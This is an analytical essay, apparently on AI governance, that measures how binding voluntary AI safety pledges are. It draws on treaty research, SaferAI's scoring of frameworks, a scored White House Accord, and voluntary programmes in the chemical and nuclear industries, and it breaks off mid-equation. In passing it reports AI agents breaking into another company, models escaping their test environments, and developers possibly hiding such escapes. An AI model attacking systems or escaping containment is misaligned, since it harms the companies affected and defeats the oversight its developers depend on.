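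The White House results contain at least one clear sign of confusion. No company met the indicator on helping citizens to understand AI, although explaining AI to the public costs little and makes a company look good. The likely reason is that nobody knew what would satisfy the promise, or that the researchers expected more than the companies did. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure, a difference that a one-sentence definition could have settled in advance.

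These results contain less evidence that companies were unable to comply. Stability AI and Cohere are small and scored below average, which could reflect a lack of staff. But Anthropic was also far smaller than Apple or IBM, and it outscored both by a wide margin.

The missing safety evaluations look more like unwillingness. Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia all reported their models' capabilities but got no point for reporting safety evaluations, though all three could afford to run and publish some. An unfavourable result could put off customers. Still, the pledge covered only certain new models, and the companies may have thought theirs fell outside it. The government could have written to all three to tell them which models counted and ask for the results within three months. A company that then published its results would probably have been confused about what the pledge required, whereas one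 that still refused while its rivals published theirs would have been unwilling.

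## Measuring the strength of a commitment

A company can earn a perfect compliance record by promising very little. Suppose a lenient pledge requires 10 extra days of testing before each release, and the companies that sign it do 90% of what they promised. A demanding pledge requires 40 extra days, and its signatories do half. The lenient pledge has a much higher compliance rate, but it adds only 9 days of testing, while the demanding one adds 20.

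This comparison assumes that fulfilling half of a commitment is worth about half as much as fulfilling all of it. That is roughly true of extra testing, but not of protecting a model's weights from theft, because guarding them on only half the days of the year provides almost no protection.

### Depth and compliance

The depth of a commitment is how far it requires a company to depart from what it would have done anyway. The demanding pledge has a depth of 40 days for a company that had planned no extra testing, and zero for a company that had already planned all 40 and can comply fully without changing its plans.

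In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) applied this idea to treaties. They argued that most treaties require only modest changes from governments, which therefore have little to gain by cheating. They were responding to scholars who saw that governments keep most of the treaties they sign, although few treaties carry penalties, and concluded that penalties hardly matter.

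They compared the scholars to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras that lost three-quarters of their rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

Arms control agreements often required little change from the countries that signed them. A 1972 agreement froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range land-based missiles, but the United States was building none at the time and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. The next agreement, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

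Downs and colleagues also calculated how much punishment a deeper treaty needs. In their example, two countries each start with a tariff of 100%, and each punishes cheating by raising its tariff again for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Bigger cuts need longer punishment because they make cheating more tempting. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

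The history of trade agreements fits this calculation. Under the old rules, either side in a dispute could veto the panel's report. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also removed the veto and made retaliation against cheats nearly automatic.

The hardest cases for the argument are the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War, which cut weapons deeply with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements work with little enforcement, but they doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway. AI pledges are hard to measure for the same reason. If OpenAI tightens its controls after its own agents have attacked another company, nobody can say with confidence how much of the change was due to a pledge signed that autumn.

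Sometimes the wording settles the matter. The Paris promise to support outside testing has no depth, because "existing practices" are enough to keep it.

### Whether penalties are the remedy

Downs and colleagues argued against what they called the managerial school. Two of its leading members, Chayes and Chayes (1993), held in *On Compliance* that governments often break treaties without deciding to. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the staff or money to comply, or social and economic conditions may have changed. On this view, the remedies are clearer rules, practical help, better ways to settle disputes and more openness about what each party is doing.

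Chayes and Chayes gave several reasons to expect governments to comply. Negotiators spend years adjusting a treaty to the interests of those who will have to live with it, and often discover those interests in the process. Once a rule exists, officials follow it by routine because they do not have time to reconsider every rule. Penalties are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful value.

They also defended shallow agreements. A loose text can lead to more serious attention to the problem, even though it may look like the least that everyone could accept. The White House Accord had no dates when the companies signed it but had several nine weeks later.

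Downs and colleagues answered with cases of deliberate cheating. Under a naval treaty of the 1920s that limited the size of warships, one Japanese cruiser and one Italian ship were each 20% larger than their governments had announced. Unclear wording or a lack of staff cannot explain why a navy would build a ship too large and then misreport its size.

Both sides accept that compliance alone is a poor measure of success. Chayes and Chayes mention an international whaling agreement whose members stayed within their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. They also doubt that anyone can calculate a general rate of compliance, and ask how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its consistent respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Similarly, if an AI company tests 19 harmless models properly but skips the test for one dangerous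 model, a compliance rate of 95% is a poor description of its conduct.

The managerial remedies suit commitments that companies have little reason to break, such as using a common report format. They are much less promising for a commitment to hold back a finished model. Few AI pledges have been demanding enough to test the two views against each other.

### Seven components of strength

Depth is one of several things that determine how firmly a commitment binds. An observer can look for all of them:

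| Component | What makes the commitment stronger | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Outsiders can tell a breach from compliance | Ask two people to judge the same conduct separately and see whether they agree |
| Depth | The company has to change its conduct at some cost | Compare the text with earlier conduct, and estimate the money or time lost |
| Escape clauses | There are few, and the company does not judge alone whether they apply | Look for conditions and for phrases such as "may" and "as appropriate" |
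| Withdrawal | The company must give long public notice or get someone else's consent | Read the rules for amendments, and compare old versions |
| Verification | Outsiders can detect a breach and report it | Find out what they can see and who controls what they publish |
| Cost of breach | The company would lose more than it gains | List fines and lost contracts, and see what followed earlier breaches |
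| Resources already spent | The company has paid for things it would need only if it meant to comply | Look for staff, equipment, contracts and delayed products |

Let *K* be what it would cost a company to keep a promise, *d* the chance that outsiders detect a breach, *D* the company's loss if they do, and *W* its loss from openly withdrawing the promise. A company that considers only its own interests will keep the promise when *K* is less than both *dD* and *W*.

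Suppose keeping a promise would cost a company $60 million. Outsiders have a 50% chance of detecting a breach, and detection would cost the company $200 million, so the expected loss from cheating is $100 million. But if withdrawing the promise would cost only $20 million in bad publicity, the company will withdraw it. Neither better monitoring nor a larger penalty for cheating would change its decision. A six-month notice period might, because the company would have to keep the promise in the meantime, and an early launch might no longer be worth much by the end.

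The other components affect a commitment's strength by changing these four numbers. A deep promise has a high *K*. Vague wording and escape clauses reduce *D*, because they let a company deny that it broke its promise. Resources already spent can reduce *K*. For example, a developer that has built a secure computing centre pays little more to keep a promise to use it.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and closed options

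Outsiders also have to judge whether a company means what it promises. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for statements that require no sacrifice to make and carry no penalty for going back on them. For example, xAI writes in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models", which a careless company could also write.

Cheap talk can still be useful when companies have a coordination problem. If a developer announces it will use a certain test format, its rivals can believe it, because it gains nothing by misleading them about a format it wants to share. Talk is less reliable in the earlier assurance table. A company that plans to skip testing gets 3 if its rival tests and 2 if its rival skips, so it has a reason to announce it will test. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company benefits if its rivals believe it will comply, whatever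 it intends.

A costly signal is more convincing because a company that intended to break its word would not find it worth sending. Suppose a developer would gain 10 points if its rivals believed that it was slowing down. To convince them, it could let outside evaluators read its internal records. An honest developer would lose 3 points through staff time and leaks, but a developer with a secret training run would lose 12 because the evaluators would find the run. Only the honest developer would let them in. If developers could edit the evaluators' report, the dishonest developer might lose only 5 points. Both would then let the evaluators in, and the rivals could not tell which developer was honest.

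*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines such signals between countries, in particular how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is to tie one's own hands, which means ensuring that breaking a promise later would do more harm to the promiser. A public promise does this if breaking it would damage a reputation that the promiser values. Anthropic tied its hands in this way when it promised to pause. It received bad press for withdrawing the promise, but that penalty was not large enough to stop it.

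A promiser can also remove its own ability to do what it has promised not to do, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, a developer could encrypt its model's weights and give an outside trustee one of the two keys needed to release them. Managers who later changed their minds could not release the model without the trustee. This would work only if the company kept no other copy of the weights, and a slow or mistaken trustee would be a nuisance.

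Patell and Guest describe two reasons why a signal that is convincing today may stop being convincing, and both apply to companies as well. The gain from breaking a promise may grow until it far exceeds the penalty. A $100 million penalty might deter a developer whose early launch would earn $50 million, but not one whose next model could earn $5 billion. The people in charge may also be replaced or change their minds. Money spent on safety in 2026 is weaker evidence about whoever runs the company in 2029 than about the managers who spent it. Removing an option protects better against both problems, as long as nobody can restore it.

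### Twelve safety frameworks

The safety non-profit SaferAI has made the most detailed attempt to score written commitments. Its December 2025 paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, covers the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising to do so in Seoul. The researchers derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. Within each area, they weighted the criteria by their own judgment of what matters most for managing risk.

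Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion, for example, requires a company to state the greatest risk it is willing to accept for each type of danger, such as a number of deaths. A framework scores 0% if it does not mention the subject, 100% if it could hardly be better, and one of five fixed scores in between. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed all 780 scores.

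Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 got 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers then imagined a company that adopted the best practice found in any framework for every criterion:

| Area | Median | Best company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
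| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The imaginary company's 54% is three times the median, which suggests that most companies could promise much more than they do. In governance, firms can copy audit and board committees from banks and airlines, so the low median probably reflects a choice not to adopt known practices. In risk analysis, even the combined score is only 39%. The researchers suggest that good methods may not exist yet, in which case companies would need more research before they could make stronger promises.

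However, the 54% does not show that any one company could do all these things at once. Suppose company A scores 90% on audits and 10% on testing, while company B scores the reverse. Each averages 50%, but their combined score is 90%, even though neither has shown that one company can do both. Also, 16 of the 65 top scores came from companies outside the five that the researchers counted as the frontier. A company with weaker models can promise to pause at a dangerous level of capability without expecting to reach it soon. The combined score is therefore better evidence of what companies are willing to put in writing than of what they could do under pressure.

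SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42.

The method is useful for tracking how one company's wording changes over time. Between its February 2025 draft and the final version in August, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places, dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and removed specific capability thresholds. Between the two versions, it released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

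### Scoring the White House Accord

The scores below use the same seven components to show how much the deadlines of 3 December 2026 strengthened the White House Accord. Each score is a judgment from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and another scorer could reasonably change several by a point.

| Component | September | December | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 2 | The text named four layers of control without dates or standards. It now has dates, but companies still write the standards |
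| Depth | 1 | 1 | Companies must set up oversight, but need not hold back any model |
| Escape clauses | 2 | 2 | Nothing suspends the Accord if a rival ignores it, but "should" leaves some room |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 0 | A company can leave at any time without notice |
| Verification | 1 | 1 | An outside auditor checks the controls, but the company chooses the auditor and need not publish the findings |
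| Cost of breach | 1 | 1 | A breach would be embarrassing, but no penalty exists |
| Resources already spent | 0 | 1 | Signing required no spending. By December, some signatories had engaged outside evaluators |
| **Total out of 21** | **6 (29%)** | **8 (38%)** | |

The deadline makes the commitment more precise, because a missed deadline is easy to recognise. A score of 3 would require a shared testing method, because two auditors could otherwise approve very different controls.

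The SaferAI scores give a rough idea of how much the depth varies between signatories. On outside audits, Anthropic's 2025 framework scored 75% and OpenAI's 50%, while those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. On a board committee for risk, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic 25% and the other four signatories 10% or less. None of the six scored above 25% on internal audit. Judging by the frameworks, the Accord required much more new oversight from Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI than from OpenAI, though some companies may already have had such arrangements without mentioning them.

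Oversight still demands much less of a company than restraint does. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord as saying that the board committee must "ensure any issues identified are remediated". The Accord sets no deadline for repairs and does not require a company to delay a release until they are made. A company could launch a faulty model in March, repair it in June and claim to have complied.

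The consequences of breach are the hardest component to score. A missed deadline is easier to notice than a failure to keep a vague promise, and the White House could create problems for a company that embarrassed it, but nobody has announced any consequences. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still called the Accord nonbinding after the companies had agreed to the dates.

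Most signatories had spent little by 3 December. OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged outside evaluators, but both had promised to do so before the Accord existed, so only part of that spending is evidence of commitment to the Accord. If all six companies meet the December and January deadlines, this score should rise to 2.

Three amendments would strengthen the commitment more than the deadlines did. Requiring companies to hold back a model until they had fixed any serious fault could raise the score for depth to 3. Publishing the auditors' main findings could raise verification to 2, and requiring six months' notice to leave could raise withdrawal to 2. The total would then be 13 out of 21, or 62%, but the companies would be much less likely to sign.

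### The strength of a common protocol

A common evaluation protocol needs strong commitments only where a company could gain by departing from it. Once developers share a report format, none benefits from using another, so a penalty for doing so would add nothing. A long notice period could even make it harder to replace an outdated test. The protocol does need strong commitments on thresholds, publication of results and control of the test.

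A threshold constrains a company only if the company fixes it before seeing the result. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if its model succeeds at 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model succeeds at 23%. A developer that can still edit the threshold may decide that it should have been 25%. It can also make the threshold vaguer. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework defined one danger level for automated research partly by an example, a doubling of the rate of progress seen in 2020–2024. The next version referred only to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". The company may have had a good scientific reason for the change, but it made it harder for an outsider to show that a model had crossed the threshold.

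Developers need to update their thresholds as tests improve. A protocol could allow this by holding each model to the version in force when its training began. The developer could then change the thresholds for later models, but not for one already in training.

The protocol must also require publication whatever the result. All twelve frameworks in SaferAI's assessment scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Many evaluators may publish freely, as METR believes it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they depend on the company's goodwill each time. A stronger protocol would let a company remove only specified kinds of information, such as instructions for making a weapon, and would let the evaluator state how much the company removed and whether the removals affected the conclusions.

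For an evaluation to be under outside control, the evaluator should choose at least some of the tasks, decide how much effort to spend on eliciting the model's abilities, and confirm that the model it tests is the one the company will release. If the company controls even one of these, it may be able to determine the result. No framework scored above 25% for giving outsiders a part in designing or checking its evaluation methods. Anthropic's promise of roughly annual outside reviews covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had followed its procedure without checking whether the procedure worked.

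Even a protocol with all three protections covers only testing and reporting, so the strength of the company's promise to act on the result needs a separate score.

### Weights and predictions

The Accord's totals depend on weighting every component equally. An official who wants to know whether companies have met their deadlines might give precision more weight, which would make the December meeting look like a bigger step. Someone who wants to know what will happen when a launch is at stake might count only depth, withdrawal, verification and the cost of breach. On those four, the Accord scores 3 out of 12 both before and after the meeting.

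Adding the scores is questionable too. In the earlier calculation, a company that could withdraw at little loss did so however good the monitoring was, so a high score for verification could not make up for a zero on withdrawal. Multiplying the scores instead would let that zero reduce the Accord's total to zero on both dates. That total is too low, because a company would lose something by leaving an agreement with the president even without a notice rule. But the sum is too high, because it includes two points for the Accord's lack of escape clauses. Companies have little need for such clauses when the text never stops them from releasing a model.

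SaferAI's weights are open to similar doubts. If governance did not count, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, by about 33% to 29%, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. If governance counted for half the total, Anthropic would lead OpenAI by about 39% to 34%. Both companies stay ahead of the other ten under either weighting, so that finding is more reliable than any claim about which of the two has the stronger framework.

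The best way to justify the weights would be to test which components predicted companies' past conduct. Too few companies have had to keep a promise that was expensive to keep for anyone to do this yet. SaferAI's assessment and the study of the 2023 White House commitments have eight companies in common and rank them in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 (1 would mean the same order). Chance would seldom produce such a close match among eight companies. But both studies relied on documents that the companies had published, and the White House study covers conduct only up to the end of 2024, before most of the frameworks existed. The match may therefore show only that companies that document their conduct well also tend to write fuller promises.

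Companies' scores match their conduct in some cases but not in others. OpenAI's framework, which scored second, required safeguards during the development of a highly dangerous model, and the company paused some training in August 2026 when its controls were inadequate. xAI scored 75% for its commitment to disclose risks to the public, although it had released Grok 4 without the safety report it had promised. A score for a written commitment is also a poor guide to conduct if the company can rewrite the commitment. Anthropic's framework scored highest, and the company replaced it two months after the assessment appeared.

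Even a strong correlation would not show that strong commitments cause good conduct. Companies choose their own wording, and a company that already intends to be careful loses little by making a firm promise. A company may also weaken its wording because it plans to take more risks. More convincing evidence would come from a change the company did not choose, such as a customer requiring all its suppliers to accept the same notice period, or from scores that researchers published before a promise became hard to keep. The Accord could provide such a test the first time an auditor reports a serious fault shortly before a launch, if someone outside the company hears about it.

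## What voluntary programmes in other industries achieved

Other industries have run voluntary safety and environmental programmes for decades, long enough for researchers to compare companies that joined with similar ones that did not.

### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Each company chose its own targets, judged its own progress and sent the association a report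 signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company for ignoring the codes but had never done so.

In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They used the emissions that plants had to report to the US government from 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They calculated how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and type of product.

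The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, which gave them the most to lose from the industry's bad name. They also tended to pollute more than expected for their size and products. A heavy polluter could learn more from the other members, but it could also use membership to deflect blame, for example by telling a court after an accident that it had followed the industry's accepted practice.

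Members did not improve faster than other companies. In the simpler analysis, they fell behind by about one-twentieth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but the margin of error allowed for a small benefit at most. After 1990, emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before at the average non-member, but only about 2 points faster at members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it, in which case it reduced pollution mostly at companies that had made no commitment.

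Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, accounted more carefully for the fact that companies choose whether to join. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join Responsible Care, and if it does, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, although nothing there has changed. Comparing plants whose membership differs for this kind of reason gives better evidence of the programme's effect than comparing plants whose membership differs because some were already dirty. Using this method and a similar one on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so this increase would cancel between three and four years of progress.

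The size of that increase is uncertain. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the same researchers found increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. But neither they nor King and Lenox found that membership reduced pollution on average.

The programme may have done much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100 plants. Preventing accidents at even the lower rate would save $180 million a year.

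The difference is probably due to who bears the harm. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, so the company has good reason to use what it learns from other members about preventing one. Routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The programme's many workshops could therefore help companies that didn't know how to prevent accidents, but they gave companies little new reason to spend money on cutting emissions.

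### Adding an outside auditor

King and Lenox concluded that "informed outsiders" might have to check on members and punish those that cheated. In 2002 the association announced that independent firms would certify every member. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

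Studies of the certification itself are less encouraging. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after 2005, at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

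This may be because of what the auditors checked. In a 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues noted that certification required a company to have a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but did not require any particular level of emissions. A company with modest goals could therefore pass if it kept good records. The programme could also add less over time, because by 2002 laws covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

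### ISO 14001

The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched in 1996. A factory that wants the certificate must review its environmental practices, adopt a plan, assign responsibilities and have a way of correcting problems. In the standard's early years, setting this up and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per factory. Auditors return every year.

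Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), examined 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 had the certificate by December 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of clean air rules. Facilities with middling records were the most likely to seek certification, so they adjusted the comparison for each facility's estimated chance of joining. They concluded that certification reduced the time in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. With the margin of error, the reduction could be anywhere from about 4 to 52 days.

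Nearly all of this estimate comes from the adjustment. The article gives the average time in breach as 11.4% for certified facilities and 12.5% for the others, a gap of only four days a year. (Elsewhere it gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, so one of these figures must be wrong.) For the true effect to be 25 days, the certified facilities would have had to be in breach nearly a fifth of the time without the certificate. That is possible, but it has to be inferred because nobody observed it. Some facilities also got their certificates during the two years in question, so part of their conduct in that period came before certification.

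Other research on the standard is mixed. Prakash and Potoski's later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that certified facilities on average also pollute less. Vidovic and colleagues cite studies that agree and one that found no link between certification and lower emissions. They discount several early favourable studies. In some of these, the opinions on how well certification worked probably came from the managers who had chosen it.

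### Inspectors that insurers and a regulator listened to

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has the best reputation of the voluntary programmes and is the hardest to evaluate. American nuclear operators set it up after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. By the end of 1980, according to David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, every American utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined. By 1985 INPO had more than 400 staff and a budget of $44 million. It inspected plants, accredited training and told each operator what had gone wrong at the others.

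INPO used experienced people from other plants as inspectors and gave each plant a confidential grade. James Ellis, who headed the institute, said it held members to account partly through industry pressure and insurance rates. Devanney, a harsh critic of the nuclear regulator, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If that is right, membership is voluntary only in name, and INPO resembles FINRA, the self-regulator that American stockbroking firms have to join.

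Operators also had an unusual reason to care about one another's plants, because under American law they all contribute to the damages if one has a serious accident. Suppose an accident would cost 1,000, shared equally among 50 operators, and an inspection that costs 2 lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The inspection saves the operators 10 on average, or 0.2 each. No operator would pay 2 alone to inspect another's plant, but if all 50 share the cost, each pays 0.04 and still saves 0.2.

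Individual plants also faced a threat from the government, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a plant to close. King and Lenox report that INPO twice shared its findings about a member with the NRC, which in one case inspected the plant and shut it down. King and Lenox, drawing on Joseph Rees's history of INPO, also point out that regulation limited competition between utilities. An operator was therefore unlikely to lose customers by explaining its mistakes to another.

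Nuclear plants became more reliable. The industry's trade body claimed that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every operator had joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident. Counting shutdowns is also a risky way to measure safety. In 1989 INPO's president complained to the NRC that too much emphasis on such figures could encourage unsafe practices. For example, an operator who wants a good record might hesitate to shut down a reactor that needs it.

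### A standard that needed no inspectors

ISO has also published thousands of technical standards, and some of them, such as those for shipping containers, spread with very little enforcement. In the early 1960s the American line Sea-Land used 35-foot containers and its competitor Matson used 24-foot ones, so equipment built for one company's containers did not suit the other's. After years of argument, ISO's members agreed on a few common lengths, including 20 and 40 feet, and on a standard corner fitting that cranes, ships and lorries could all lock onto.

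Standardising shipping containers was a coordination problem in which each company preferred its own solution. Sea-Land had thousands of containers of a nonstandard length and kept using them for years. As more ports and railways equipped themselves for the common sizes, those sizes became more useful to other companies, and Sea-Land eventually switched. ISO could not fine anyone, but it did not need to, because companies with nonstandard containers had problems whenever a port could not handle them.

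The need for containers to fit the same cranes doesn't give manufacturers a reason to make them strong. A badly welded container fits a crane as well as a sound one and is cheaper to make, but if it fails, it may injure someone who had no part in choosing it. Governments therefore agreed on a treaty in 1972 that requires containers to pass safety tests and carry a plate to prove it. Similarly, AI developers have their own reasons to share a format for reporting evaluations, but not to test as hard as they can.

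### Which studies separate selection from effect

A programme can look better than it is if careful companies join, or worse if companies in trouble do. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger judged in their draft that the main bias in Responsible Care came from companies in trouble joining, so a simple comparison of members with non-members makes the programme look worse than it is. The studies account for who joins in different ways, and each relies on an assumption that could be false.

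| Evidence | How it allows for who joined | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox, pollution | Compares each firm with itself over time | The few firms that joined or left after 1990 are typical |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, pollution | Uses pressure on a firm's other plants | Plants of one firm do not pass cleaner methods to each other |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, accidents | Uses pressure on the firm over pollution | That pressure does not itself prevent accidents |
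| Potoski and Prakash, legal breaches | Estimates each facility's chance of joining | High emissions do not themselves lead to breaches |
| Vidovic and colleagues, Li and colleagues, certification | Compare changes at members and non-members | Both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend |
| INPO's record | Does not | Nothing else made plants safer after 1979 |

The assumption about accidents looks the most doubtful. A company under pressure over pollution may repair valves and retrain staff, which would prevent accidents whether or not it had joined a programme. That could be why the estimate was more than four times the matching estimate, although matching cannot account for differences that the data do not record. Potoski and Prakash report that their result did not depend on the assumption about emissions, but without it they rely more heavily on the mathematical form of their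 model. The evidence on Responsible Care and pollution is the most convincing, because two teams using different methods failed to find a benefit.

Self-selection therefore cannot fully explain Responsible Care's poor results. Lenox (2004) discusses free riding as another explanation in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*. Companies that free ride benefit from a programme but leave the effort to others. A better reputation for the chemical industry helped every chemical company, including members that did little and companies that never joined. An ISO 14001 certificate, by contrast, belongs to a particular factory, and the company can show it to customers and regulators. Potoski and Prakash argue that companies bear the cost because of this private benefit. The contrast between the two programmes fits their argument, but the programmes also differed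 in many other ways.

Audits alone do not seem to explain ISO 14001's better results. Managers and regulators told Potoski and Prakash that audits discouraged members from shirking, but Responsible Care adopted nearly the same kind of audit in 2005 and did not improve afterwards. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. An audit of management systems is good at finding lapsed permits and missed reports, which a factory has a reason to fix because the law already penalises them. Much of the pollution that Responsible Care was supposed to reduce carried no such penalty. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would work if the law were weaker.

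Outside threats seem to help most when they fall on individual companies. The NRC could close a single nuclear plant, whereas the new laws that the chemical industry feared throughout the 1990s would have burdened good and bad companies alike. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a White House commission considered an INPO for offshore oil drilling, and its co-chairman said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). No study has shown how much of INPO's success was due to the regulator, the insurers or the inspectors, since all three were at work at the same time.

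### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers share a reputation, as chemical companies do. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people demanded regulation of the whole industry. Like chemical companies, developers also set their own targets and know far more about their own conduct than outsiders can find out.

The White House Accord is most like Responsible Care after 2005, because its auditors also check a company's controls rather than the harm it causes. The chemical industry's experience is a reason to expect little from such audits alone. They might still achieve more in AI, because chemical plants had been inspected for decades by 2005, whereas inspections of most AI companies have barely begun. The first outsiders to examine a company's controls are likely to find faults that the company will be glad to fix.

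The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a less suitable model for AI than its success suggests. AI developers compete fiercely for customers, so a company that describes a failure in detail may help a rival. Developers also do not pay for each other's accidents, and no American agency can close an AI laboratory the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor. An institute that copied INPO's inspections without the nuclear industry's conditions would have much less influence over a company that ignored its advice.

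The research methods transfer to AI even less well. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, while six signed the Accord. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger remark that nearly all firms in a concentrated industry tend to adopt such a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. That was true of INPO and is nearly true of the leading American AI developers. The chemical studies also followed plants for ten years or more, while the products and main pollutants stayed much the same. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in one year, so a change in its safety record could come from a new model, a new use or a new pledge.

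AI also has no agreed outcome to count. King and Lenox could study the programme only because the law made plants report emissions of named chemicals, whether or not they had joined, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. The AI harms that worry people most are rare or have not happened. If each of six companies had a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, a pledge that halved that risk would raise the chance of a decade without a disaster from about 30% to 55%, so ten quiet years would be weak evidence that the pledge had worked.

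Researchers could instead count lesser events, such as models that escape their test environments or known faults left unrepaired for 90 days. These are common enough to compare over a few years. But outsiders now learn of most such events from the companies themselves, and INPO's complaint about shutdowns would apply here too. A developer that expected criticism for each escape it reported could improve its figures by watching its models less closely.

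## Auditors, standards bodies and legal penalties

A developer has less reason to hide an escape to avoid criticism if hiding it carries a bigger penalty. Outside auditors, a shared standards body and the law can all raise the penalty for breaking a commitment or make a breach easier to detect. The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how much difference these changes make.

### How a penalty changes the problem

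In that table, each company gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both defect. A company that defects alone gets 4, and the other gets −1. Now suppose that a company that defects has a 25% chance of having to pay a fine of 6. The expected penalty is 1.5, which reduces every payoff from defecting:

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | −1, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

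A now does better by complying if B complies (3 versus 2.5), but still does better by defecting if B defects (−0.5 versus −1), so the penalty has turned a motivation problem into an assurance problem.

To find how much trust A needs, let *p* be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will comply, and let *F* be the expected penalty. Complying pays 4*p* − 1 on average and defecting pays 3*p* + 1 − *F*, so complying is better when:

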